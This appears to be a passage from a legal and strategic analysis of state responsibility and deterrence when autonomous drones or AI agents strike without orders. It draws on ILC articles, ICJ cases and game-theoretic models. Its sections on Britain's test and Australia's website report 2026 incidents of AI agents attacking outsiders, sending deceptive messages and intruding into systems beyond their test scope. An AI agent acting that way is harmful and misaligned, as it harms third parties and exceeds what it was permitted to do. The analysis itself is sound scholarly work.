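Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, takes the stricter view that even an honest and reasonable mistake does not excuse an attack on civilians. The two would probably agree about the school in Minab if the UN mission was right that the Americans had not properly verified their intelligence.

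### Conduct of the armed forces, with or without orders

Once there is a breach, B has to show that the conduct was A's. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this is true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it was acting in its official capacity.

A 1929 arbitration shows how far the rule extends. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire. When he could not pay, they took him to a barracks and later shot him. No superior wanted this, but Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it. If disobedience were a defence, every government could escape responsibility by forbidding its soldiers to do wrong, and a foreign victim could rarely check what their orders had been.

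States have also paid for mistakes by forces that were trying to follow orders. On 1 April 1944, American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a target in Germany and killed 40 people. The United States had not meant to bomb a neutral country, but it paid for the damage. But payments are imperfect evidence of what the law requires, because governments often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did over Iran Air 655.

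### Contractors under Article 8

If A had hired a company to fly the drones, B's case would be harder. Article 8 covers private people only when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because it had not had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

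According to the commission, a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions also does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. The state is still responsible if the unlawful act was incidental to the mission, or if the contractor was under its effective control at the time. State A could therefore argue that it is not responsible for what a contractor's drones did, but it could not argue this about its own drones. Buying the software from a company would not give A this argument, since its own sailors would still be operating the drones.

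### Do a weapon's own choices count as the state's conduct?

Most scholars who have considered the question hold that an attack caused by a malfunction in a military's own system is an act of the state. Their reasoning differs because the International Law Commission wrote its articles on state responsibility about the conduct of people.

Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, puts the most emphasis on human conduct. She argues that a state is responsible only if human conduct helped to cause the breach, and the conduct she looks for depends on the kind of system. If an operator uses AI as a visual aid and can also see the target, the operator's conduct is enough. If an air-defence system fires by itself once switched on, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it and the limits that people set. If software recommends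 targets faster than anyone can assess them, the operator's approval may mean little, so Boutin looks to the conduct of those who adopted the system.

The fourth kind is a future AI that develops beyond human control. Boutin thinks its link to human conduct might be too weak to attribute its acts to a state on that basis. A lawyer could then use Article 8 to treat the AI itself as an agent under the state's control, but Boutin dislikes this solution because it implies that machines can have moral or legal standing. She would rather keep people in charge of them. She finds no gap in state responsibility for the systems that armed forces use now.

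Gaeta objects that Boutin's categories are inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an automatic system is enough for attribution in the second case, it should be enough in the fourth. She also denies that attribution requires human conduct to have caused the breach. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer whose reports shaped the commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation separate from natural causality. It depends on whether people were performing a function of the state. Sailors who launch armed drones are performing one, and the drones, however sophisticated, are their tools. Gaeta calls doubt about this "a dangerous intellectual exercise", because a government could blame any unlawful attack on software that nobody can explain.

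She also notes a technical problem with Boutin's solution. Article 7, the rule about disobedience, applies to state organs and others who exercise public authority, but not to private agents under Article 8. Treating a rogue AI as an Article 8 agent might therefore not make the state responsible if the AI ignored its instructions.

Pacholska's proposal would avoid that problem. She proposes changing the law to treat fully autonomous weapons, meaning future ones that could rewrite their own rules of operation, as agents of the state akin to its organs. For existing weapons, she relies on the commander's decision to use them. She proposes the change out of fairness to commanders, because if the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful decision, someone who deployed a properly tested weapon could face a military court when it went wrong. The change is less necessary if Gaeta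 is right, because a state can then be responsible for an attack even if nobody in its forces committed a crime.

These arguments only partly cover the strait case. Gaeta writes mainly about soldiers who launch an attack and hit the wrong target, whereas A's officers launched a patrol. Her reasoning still seems to apply, since patrolling with armed drones is a function of the navy. It would be harder to apply if the drones had left their hangar by themselves. B could then argue that A had failed to keep its weapons secure, because a state's omissions can be wrongful too.

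### Can A plead force majeure?

A's best remaining defence might be Article 23, on force majeure. It excuses a state if an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to meet an obligation. It does not apply if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had assumed the risk of it.

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) concludes that the defence of force majeure should never cover an autonomous weapon. Albader argues that malfunctions are foreseeable, citing a semi-autonomous weapon that killed several South African soldiers in 2007. She also argues that a malfunction is not beyond the control of a state that chose to use the weapon. She concedes that a state might be unable to stop weapons that outsiders had hijacked, but thinks the state assumed this risk too when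 it deployed them. She points to the treaty on damage by space objects, under which a launching state is liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault.

Albader's argument about risk probably goes too far. States agreed to the rule on space objects in a treaty, but no such treaty exists for autonomous weapons. The commission wrote that a state's acceptance of a risk must be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Flying a drone near B's coast hardly meets that description. Albader accepts that force majeure could cover bombs that fall from an aircraft in unavoidable distress, even though the air force chose to fly it with bombs on board. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical malfunction usually counts as force majeure, unlike an overlooked design fault in a weapon.

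Even so, the defence would rarely succeed. In 1906 gunners on a French warship accidentally killed an American aboard a passing ship during target practice, and France paid because the gunners had been careless. A corrupted map file would be a poor excuse for A, since the navy supplied the map and could have checked it. A would have a better excuse if lightning disabled a well-protected drone and released its bomb.

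If C hijacked the drones, A might not need the defence, because it could argue that the attack was C's conduct, just as an army is not normally responsible for what a thief does with a stolen rifle. B could reply that A had failed to secure the drones, but that is a claim about negligence and not about the attack itself.

| Author | Why a fully autonomous weapon's attack is the state's act | Is force majeure available? |
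|---|---|---|
| Boutin | Human decisions behind it, or possibly Article 8 if that link is too weak | Does not rely on it; suggests that states discuss liability without fault |
| Pacholska | The commander's decision to use it; in future, the weapon could count as a state agent | Usually for a mechanical malfunction |
| Gaeta | The armed forces used it as a tool | In theory, but the conditions are hard to meet |
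| Albader | The armed forces deployed it, as with any other weapon | Never |

### What A owes B

If A has no excuse, Article 31 requires it to make full reparation for the injury. A would have to pay for a new radar station and compensate the technicians' families, and it might have to apologize formally. Under Article 30 it must also end any continuing breach and, if the circumstances require, guarantee that the breach will not recur. These duties may matter more to B than the money, because B could demand that A ground the drones until engineers find the fault, without proving that anyone ordered the strike.

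Even if A successfully pleads force majeure, it might still have to compensate B for its losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open. B would also need a court to hear its claim, and the International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, which A might not have done.

### Is an accident an armed attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the court reserved this term for the gravest uses of force, distinguished by their scale and effects from a "mere frontier incident", so small border clashes may not qualify. But in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, the court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough. An attack that destroys a military radar station and kills four people might also be enough.

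Passages in both judgments suggest that intent matters. In *Nicaragua*, the court said it could not easily decide whether incursions from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks, because it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motives.

*Oil Platforms* concerned American strikes on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War. The United States said it was responding to a missile that had hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine that had damaged an American warship. The court found the evidence of Iran's responsibility insufficient. It added that the missile, if fired from where the United States alleged, more than 100 km away, could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. The court also saw no proof that whoever laid a mine that struck another tanker specifically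 meant to harm American ships.

An autonomous drone that picks its own target resembles that missile, so A could cite the judgment to argue that it had not made an armed attack on B. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, rejected any requirement that an attacker intend to hit a particular state in 2004. A ship's crew needs to defend itself whether or not the attacker knew whose ship it was. The court's remarks also support A less than they appear to, because a minelayer who does not care which ship he sinks still means to sink one, whereas A's officers may not have meant to hit anything.

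The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, discusses a closer case, in which one state's spying unexpectedly does serious damage to another's critical infrastructure. Most of the lawyers thought that intent was irrelevant and that only scale and effects could make an operation an armed attack. They added that the victim's response would still have to be necessary, and that this would be a significant hurdle. Some of the other lawyers refused to call unintended damage an armed attack.

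Self-defence must be necessary, so a state may use force to stop an attack or prevent its continuation, but not to punish one that is over. If all twelve drones have crashed and A has grounded the rest, bombing the drone base the next day would be hard to justify, whether or not self-defence requires the attack to be intentional. Intent matters more if a rogue system is still sending drones and A cannot recall them. B could then strike the base or its control centre if intent is not required. Otherwise, B would need another legal basis for that strike, although it could shoot down the drones in its own airspace.

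B should also contact A before it acts. In *Oil Platforms*, the court noted that the United States had complained to Iran about minelaying but not about military activity on the platforms. It took this as a sign that destroying the platforms had not been necessary. If B never asks A to ground its drones, A can likewise argue that B's response was unnecessary.

### Retaliation in error

B might bomb A's base in response to a strike and then learn that C had staged it. On the stricter view, B has broken the ban on force, however good its evidence seemed. Article 51 requires an attack to have occurred. The court in *Oil Platforms* called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", leaving no room for discretion. The commission's articles list six circumstances that can excuse a breach, and mistake is not one of them.

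Some lawyers would accept an honest and reasonable mistake, as many countries' criminal laws do for a person who wrongly believes that he is under attack. A government has to act on the evidence it has, and it may lose the means to defend itself if it waits until it is certain. The United States invoked self-defence after the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, but the case was settled before the International Court of Justice could rule on the argument. Scholars returned to the debate after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

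The stricter view seems better as a rule about who pays compensation, because A's sailors are dead either way and A did nothing to deserve the attack. It is harsher as a judgment of B's leaders, who may have done all anyone could in the time they had. A court could take account of that when considering blame, or perhaps the form of an apology, and still require compensation. Even the more lenient rule would not help B if it had retaliated within hours without asking A for an explanation, since that would hardly be reasonable.

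If B acted unlawfully, it would owe A the same full reparation that A would have owed for the radar station. B would also have to stop its attacks, and A might have a right of self-defence against them. If the drones were A's but nobody had ordered the strike, each state could owe the other reparation. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission heard claims from both states after their war of 1998 to 2000. In 2009 it awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and about $164 million to Eritrea.

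Countermeasures would be a safer response for B. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a trade agreement, that a state may take to make another state stop a breach or make reparation for it. They must be proportionate and may not involve force, and B would first have to call on A to meet its obligations. They suit B's position because they require that A breached an obligation, not that A ordered the strike. B still takes a risk, since the commission warned that a state that misjudges the facts may be responsible for its own conduct. If C had staged the strike, B would owe A reparation for the suspended trade, but far less than it would owe for bombing a base.

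A state facing a rogue cyber agent might also plead necessity under Article 25, which can excuse breaching an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The other state need not have done anything wrong. B might plead necessity for disabling a server in A from which an agent was shutting down hospitals, even before B knew who was running the agent. But the plea would fail if disabling the server seriously impaired an essential interest of A's.

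### Private AI and the duty of due diligence

A state is not normally responsible for the acts of a company based there, including when the company runs the AI. But the state may still have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from its territory, a duty called due diligence. The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, since the Albanians kept a close watch on the strait. The court held that Albania should have warned the ships and ordered it to pay more than £840,000.

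The court accepted that a state does not necessarily know about every unlawful act in territory it controls. But because that control can prevent a foreign victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The same reasoning might help a state harmed by an AI if it needs logs from a data centre abroad. However, the court held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when it tried to collect evidence itself by sweeping the channel for mines without permission three weeks after the explosions.

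In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice explained that a duty to prevent requires a state to do what it reasonably can, but not necessarily to succeed. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the care required can change with new knowledge and is greater for riskier activities. On that reasoning, governments should expect more of AI developers after the incidents of summer 2026 than before them.

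Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. The Netherlands said in 2019 that the duty did, while Israel said in 2020 that it had not seen enough state practice to establish a binding rule. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm.

#### Britain's test and Australia's website

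In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's agents attacked outsiders during a hacking test. The case shows that attribution can be easy even when a breach is difficult to establish. The institute is part of a government department, so its conduct is Britain's under Article 4, even though nobody had ordered the attacks. A court using Boutin's approach could rely on plenty of human conduct, including the decision to allow open internet access.

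If one of the affected people or companies was in another country, that country would still have to identify an obligation that Britain had broken. France holds that a state's unauthorised penetration of French computer systems may violate French sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law contains no such specific rule for cyber operations. On Britain's view, the agents' conduct would have to be a prohibited intervention, which requires coercing the other state, and sending deceptive messages to a volunteer programmer hardly does that. The foreign state's claim would also be modest, because the institute found no real-world harm.

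The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health statistics website in June 2026 raises the opposite difficulty. If a US government agency had sent it, Australia would have a fairly strong claim that the intrusion violated its sovereignty. But OpenAI is a company, and the agent was working on an internal test. The company's contracts with the Pentagon do not make the intrusion attributable to the United States, since Article 8 requires the state to have instructed, directed or controlled the conduct itself.

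A due diligence claim against the United States would also be weak. OpenAI did not discover the intrusion until August, so American officials can hardly have known about it in June. Australia could argue that they should have required better safeguards, but OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only in July, after the intrusion. Australia would have a better argument if a similar intrusion happened in 2027, especially if American officials had received warnings and done nothing. For the 2026 breach, Australia would probably do better to pursue OpenAI directly under Australian criminal and civil law.

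### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing special rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Pacholska quotes a 2022 report in which their expert group affirmed that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons. In 2023 the governments told the group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations.

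The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 but did not open those negotiations. Early on 21 November, it agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported wide support for a treaty, but the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

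*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the result. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states made no commitment to binding rules, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate them. The foreign ministry of Switzerland, which chaired the conference, however, called the outcome a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva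 talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

An instrument could still help B if it required A to test its drones, limit where they flew or keep a person in control of each strike. B could then show a breach by pointing to a missing safeguard. The instrument would be less likely to settle whether a strike no one ordered permits self-defence, because the convention regulates weapons in armed conflict, while the right to self-defence comes from the UN Charter.

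## Can threats of punishment still deter when the attack may not have been ordered?

International law may entitle B to compensation whether or not anyone ordered the strike, but B also wants to prevent another one. A threat of punishment can do that only if A's leaders expect that ordering a strike would leave them worse off, even if they could call it an accident.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the excuse that an attack was not ordered can weaken deterrence. State A gains *G* by ordering an attack and loses *L* if state B punishes it. B punishes A with probability *q* after an ordered attack and *r* after an unordered one. If A's leaders don't order an attack, their AI still attacks with probability *a*.

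Ordering the attack is worth *G* − *qL* to A on average. Ordering nothing is worth −*arL*, because A may have an accident and suffer punishment for it. A's leaders therefore hold back if

*L*(*q* − *ar*) > *G*.

Suppose *G* is 10, *L* is 30 and *a* is 0.1, and B punishes half of all attacks whatever their cause, so *q* and *r* are both 0.5. The left side is 30 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 13.5, which is more than 10, so the threat deters A.

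Now suppose A calls every attack an accident and B, unable to tell whether that is true, accepts the excuse half the time. Both *q* and *r* fall to 0.25, the left side falls to 6.75, and A orders the strike. B could restore deterrence by threatening a harsher punishment, but A's loss from it would have to exceed 44, compared with about 22 before.

The term *ar* has a minus sign because punishing accidents weakens deterrence. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has less to lose by ordering an attack. With reliable drones the effect is small, but if *a* were above one-third, the left side would fall below 10 even though B still punished half of all attacks. Cyber agents could raise *a* through their numbers alone. Lohn points out that the risk of accidental escalation can rise with the volume of attacks even if each attack becomes less likely to escalate.

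B would therefore do best to excuse accidents if it could recognise them. Suppose its inquiry clears A after every unordered attack but also wrongly clears it after a share *x* of ordered ones. Then *r* is zero and the left side is 15 × (1 − *x*), which stays above 10 as long as *x* is below one-third. B can thus excuse real accidents and still deter A if it mistakes fewer than a third of ordered attacks for accidents. That is hard to achieve, given how much of the evidence A controls.

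### How suspicion of one state emboldens others

This model has only one suspect, whereas *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) considers one defender facing several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender benefits from punishing the guilty party, but punishing an innocent one does it more harm than good.

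The defender can blame the wrong party, miss an attack or see one that never happened, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over Iraq, intruders stole data from American military computers. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and a US team went to Abu Dhabi, where it found only servers relaying the traffic. The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and an 18-year-old Israeli. Iranian engineers missed Stuxnet for more than a year because they blamed the broken centrifuges on bad parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database. It was a simulated attack by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

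The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender punishes a suspect when it is sure enough of that suspect's guilt. A state attacks when its gain exceeds the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings. Only the extra risk counts, because the defender might punish the state even if it did nothing. In the model of the strait, that extra risk is *q* − *ar*.

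When suspicion falls on one state, others can attack with less risk of punishment. Suppose the evidence fits A and C equally well, and B punishes any state it thinks is more than 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If A and C attack equally often, B puts the chance of guilt at 50 per cent for each and punishes both. If A begins to attack twice as often as C, the chance rises to 67 per cent for A and falls to 33 per cent for C, so B stops punishing C, which then has reason to attack more. Baliga and colleagues think a similar effect may help explain American reluctance to retaliate for intrusions that investigators trace to China. Because China is already widely suspected, other hackers have good reason to work through Chinese computers.

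This does not lead to a spiral in which everyone attacks, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If every attacker doubled its rate, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much punishment after an attack. The model therefore has only one equilibrium.

Some improvements in attribution turn out to weaken deterrence.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
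|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it | An alarm is more likely to mean a real attack |
| Detecting more attacks and naming the right attacker | Strengthens it | Attackers can no longer rely on going unnoticed |
| Missing an attack instead of noticing it but being unable to pin it on the attacker | Strengthens it | Confusing cases no longer make other suspects look innocent |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can weaken it | The new cases make the defender doubt its other evidence |
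| Sharpening evidence that was already strong enough for punishment | Can weaken it | The evidence that remains unclear looks weaker by comparison |

The last effect is the least intuitive, and an example from the 2019 working version of the paper shows how it arises. A single attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from punishment. A warning follows three-quarters of its attacks, but also appears a quarter of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker uses one opportunity in four. If the defender instead gets perfect proof of a quarter of attacks, so that only half produce the ambiguous warning, the attacker uses one opportunity in three. A warning without proof is now weaker evidence of an attack, and the defender punishes it half as often as before.

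### Doubt about intent

In the strait, B knows that A's drones attacked and is unsure only whether anyone in A ordered the attack. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the closest thing to an unordered attack is a false alarm, because in both cases the defender sees signs of an attack that nobody chose. But an unordered strike kills people, and A has some control over how often such strikes happen.

A state that wants to hide its identity as the attacker needs a rival that looks more suspicious, whereas A can blame its own software. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A will order a strike this year and, if A does not, a 10 per cent chance of an unordered one. If an attack occurs, the chance that A ordered it is then about 53 per cent. If A makes its drones safer and the chance of an unordered strike falls to 2 per cent, that figure rises to about 85 per cent.

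Safer AI therefore helps deterrence both by lowering *ar* directly and by making B more willing to punish the attacks that still happen, which raises *q*. This matches the finding that fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence.

The warning that better evidence can weaken deterrence also applies here. Suppose B taps a line that A's admirals sometimes use, and occasionally records an order to attack. If B expects a recording whenever A is guilty, it will tend to acquit A when it has none. A's leaders can then give their orders in person and be safer from punishment than before B tapped the line. A state with a good source on some attacks should therefore not require the same evidence for all of them.

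Punishing the wrong state also does different harm from punishing the right state for an attack it didn't order. If B blames A for an attack by C, it bombs an uninvolved state and leaves C free to try again. If B mistakes A's accident for an ordered attack, it at least punishes the state whose weapons killed B's technicians, and A may handle those weapons more carefully afterwards. This is the main argument for punishment regardless of intent, a policy of holding a state to account for any attack by its systems.

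In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed a broader policy of holding governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. Baliga and colleagues criticise this policy. They argue that a server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, so retaliation based on it would often hit the innocent. The criticism applies less to a rule about weapons that a state's own forces operate, because B would still have to show whose weapons they were.

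### Proven orders, strict punishment and graded responses

The fairest policy towards A is to punish it only for attacks it is proven to have ordered. But if B can prove one ordered attack in five, A's expected punishment is 30 × 0.2, or 6, which is too low to deter it. Lohn observes that cyberattacks already have a reputation for going unpunished, partly because attackers expect to be able to claim innocence.

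If B punishes A regardless of intent, the figure returns to 13.5, but A suffers heavily even when it is innocent. A graded response is meant to reduce that harm. B demands something from A after any attack by A's systems and adds a heavier penalty if the evidence points to an order.

The basic demand could be compensation plus a shutdown, in which A grounds the drones until engineers find the fault. A shutdown protects B whatever caused the attack, and it deprives a guilty A of the weapon it used. Suppose A loses 8 by meeting this demand, and B obtains it after 90 per cent of attacks because its allies back such demands more readily than they would back a bombing raid. The heavier penalty is limited retaliation, for instance against the drone base, from which A loses another 22. B retaliates after 30 per cent of ordered attacks and, by mistake, after 5 per cent of unordered ones.

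| Policy | A's average loss after an ordered attack | A's average loss after an unordered attack | Net deterrent (must exceed 10) | What A saves by cutting *a* from 0.10 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven orders only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Regardless of intent | 15 | 15 | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| Graded | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 0.7 |

With these figures, the graded policy deters almost as well as strict punishment, and an innocent A loses a little more than half as much. But the policy works only if A actually bears the penalty. A might refuse to pay or to let anyone check that it had grounded the drones, and B would then have to penalize it in another way, such as by suspending trade.

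A mild option can also tempt B to avoid the severe one. Baliga and colleagues show that a less destructive means of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because a defender in doubt will use it where it would otherwise have struck hard. If B relied so heavily on compensation that it retaliated after only 5 per cent of ordered attacks, A would lose 8.3 whether or not it had ordered the strike. The net deterrent would fall to 7.5, and A would attack.

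In the paper's model, a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence, though the paper acknowledges that the model leaves out some objections, such as the danger of making nuclear responses to non-nuclear attacks seem normal. The model also assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit wants to punish it. But the victims in the earlier cases were often reluctant to retaliate even when they doubted the excuse. If A expects B to bomb the drone base only one time in ten, that threat is worth at most 3, and a demand for compensation that B will certainly pursue adds to deterrence instead of replacing a stronger threat.

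#### Announcing the policy in advance

B would do better to decide how it will respond before an attack, because it can then take into account the strikes that a firm policy would prevent. After an attack, it weighs only what it gains by punishing A for that strike. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance suffers fewer attacks, though it does not punish more in every case. In one of their examples, a defender who cannot commit retaliates half the time after both an ambiguous signal and the most informative one. With commitment, it never retaliates after the ambiguous signal and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the most informative one. B could similarly reserve military force for cases with strong evidence that A ordered the attack, and make its use very likely in those cases.

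One way to make such a promise believable is to have a machine carry it out. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade of autonomous weapons set to fire on anything that comes too close. It calls this "tripwire deterrence" if the weapons are reliable and the other side knows it. However, the weapons would fire whatever the reason for the crossing, so they would treat a drone with a corrupted map exactly like one under orders. B's threat would be more credible, but B would lose the chance to recognise an accident.

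### The incentive to take care

Threats can also influence A long before an attack, when its leaders decide how much to spend on testing. With *a* at 0.10, *r* at 0.5 and *L* at 30, A loses an average of 1.5 to punishment for accidents. Cutting *a* to 0.02 reduces that loss to 0.3, so A would spend up to 1.2 on better maps, more testing or an officer to confirm each strike. If B excuses accidents, *r* is zero and A avoids no punishment by taking these precautions.

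A would still have some reasons of its own to take care, because faulty drones fail at their missions, crash and may hit A's own ships. But those reasons don't include the safety of B's technicians, so A will neglect precautions that mainly protect them unless B punishes it for their deaths.

Compensation suits this purpose better than bombing. Economists use the same reasoning to defend strict liability, the rule that whoever causes harm pays for it, careless or not. If A has to cover B's full losses, it has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and B doesn't have to prove negligence. A bombing raid, by contrast, may do far more or far less damage to A than A's drones did to B.

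Legal writers are debating a similar question about companies. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Victims may also choose not to press a claim. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, its chief, Clément Delangue, said he wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). If victims usually respond this way, developers have little to fear from liability, though they may still worry about their reputations.

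These incentives all act on people. Punishing A may not change a rogue AI's behaviour, so B's threats can reduce the danger only by making A's leaders more careful before they lose control of it. Lohn suggests that a victim who captured an attacking agent could study how it would respond to defences or provocations, but he adds that the findings may be of little use if the attacker can update the agent remotely.

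### The debate on nuclear material and terrorists

Strategists argued over a similar policy in the 2000s, when they feared that terrorists would obtain a nuclear bomb. On 9 October 2006, after North Korea announced a nuclear test, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for the consequences of transferring nuclear weapons or material (White House, *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test*, 2006).

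That warning was about transfers, in which a state sells or hands over a weapon. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* distinguishes these from leakage, in which somebody steals a weapon or the material for one. A transfer resembles an ordered attack because the state's leaders chose it, while leakage is closer to an unordered act.

Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, wanted to threaten retaliation for both. He argued that terrorists bent on catastrophe would not respond to threats, but the states whose nuclear material they needed might. Corr's *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2005) describes the same idea as a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against any state whose poorly secured material ended up in a terrorist bomb. Corr cites a rule of American law that makes people liable if they entrust a gun or a car to someone they know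 to be incompetent. The comparison fits A fairly well if its navy armed software it knew was unreliable.

The official policy also widened. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, said the United States would hold fully accountable any state "supporting or enabling" terrorist efforts to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi (2008) thought this seemed to allow retaliation even for an accidental loss.

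#### Levi's case for treating states differently

Levi argued that the United States should rule out retaliation against Russia and Pakistan for lax security. Both already feared that terrorists might use a stolen bomb on Moscow or Islamabad, so an American threat would add little to their caution, and nobody would believe a threat to bomb Russia. A government that expected punishment would also be less willing to let Americans into its nuclear sites. If one of its weapons went missing, it would be tempted to keep quiet, and other countries would lose the chance to help recover the weapon.

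He did not want to absolve these states. The United States could make arms sales to Pakistan or nuclear technology exports to Russia conditional on good security, which would reward continued care rather than punish carelessness after a disaster.

Levi thought North Korea was different because its leaders might deliberately sell a weapon if they did not fear retaliation. He thought the United States would almost certainly be unable to tell whether they had authorised a transfer, so a threat limited to proven orders would leave a large loophole. He therefore recommended treating authorised and unauthorised transfers alike. He was less worried about concealment in this case because American investigators were better at tracing North Korean material, so North Korea's leaders had less to gain from staying silent.

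Even so, Levi wanted the punishment to be limited. The United States should use conventional force against military and industrial targets but not overthrow the regime, so that North Korea's leaders still had a reason to help find any other missing weapons. They should also expect milder treatment if they gave a warning that helped to prevent an attack. Although Levi's policy disregarded intent, it still depended on where the bomb came from, and he rejected as irresponsible and unethical a suggestion that the United States should retaliate against North Korea without tracing the bomb at all.

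#### How far the comparison holds

A resembles North Korea in the respects that mattered most to Levi. Its leaders might well have ordered the strike, since they benefit from a gap in B's radar coverage, and B can trace the drones to A. By Levi's reasoning, B should threaten to punish A whether or not its leaders intended the attack, keep the punishment limited, and reward warnings.

Levi's argument for leniency towards Russia and Pakistan depended on their own fear of the same danger. A has no such fear of a map error that sends its drones across the strait, so B's threat would do more to make A careful. Levi's case for cooperation is much stronger for a rogue AI, because it might turn on A's own forces and B would need A's engineers to stop it. An accident in a friendly state also calls for more leniency than the same accident in A, since the friendly state is unlikely to have ordered an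 attack.

Holding A responsible for its drones is also easier to justify than holding a state responsible for nuclear terrorism that a careless guard made possible. The nuclear explosion would be the deliberate act of terrorists, whereas no other party comes between A's navy and its drones. But no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so the debate about nuclear terrorism offers only arguments, and no historical evidence, about how states respond to such threats of punishment.

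### What can go wrong when a victim punishes accidents

#### Concealment

Levi's worry about silence applies to AI too. Suppose A loses control of its drones and they head for B. If A says nothing, they have a 50 per cent chance of hitting something, and B punishes A for half of such hits. A's average loss from silence is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 30, or 7.5. If A warns B, B's air defences cut the chance of a hit to 10 per cent, but B now knows whose drones they are.

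If B punishes A in full for losing control, A loses 30 by warning B, so it stays silent. If B punishes only a successful strike, A loses at most 3 by warning B, so it gives the warning. B should therefore promise in advance to reduce the penalty if A warns it promptly. Better tracing would also help, because A would lose 15 by staying silent if B were certain to identify and punish it.

Offering A a lighter punishment if it gives warning is less effective at getting it to disclose smaller faults that nobody outside its navy notices. A state that fears punishment will keep its near misses secret, so when B has to judge the next incident, it will know little about how often A's drones go wrong. B might learn more by promising never to punish A for faults that A reports before they do any harm.

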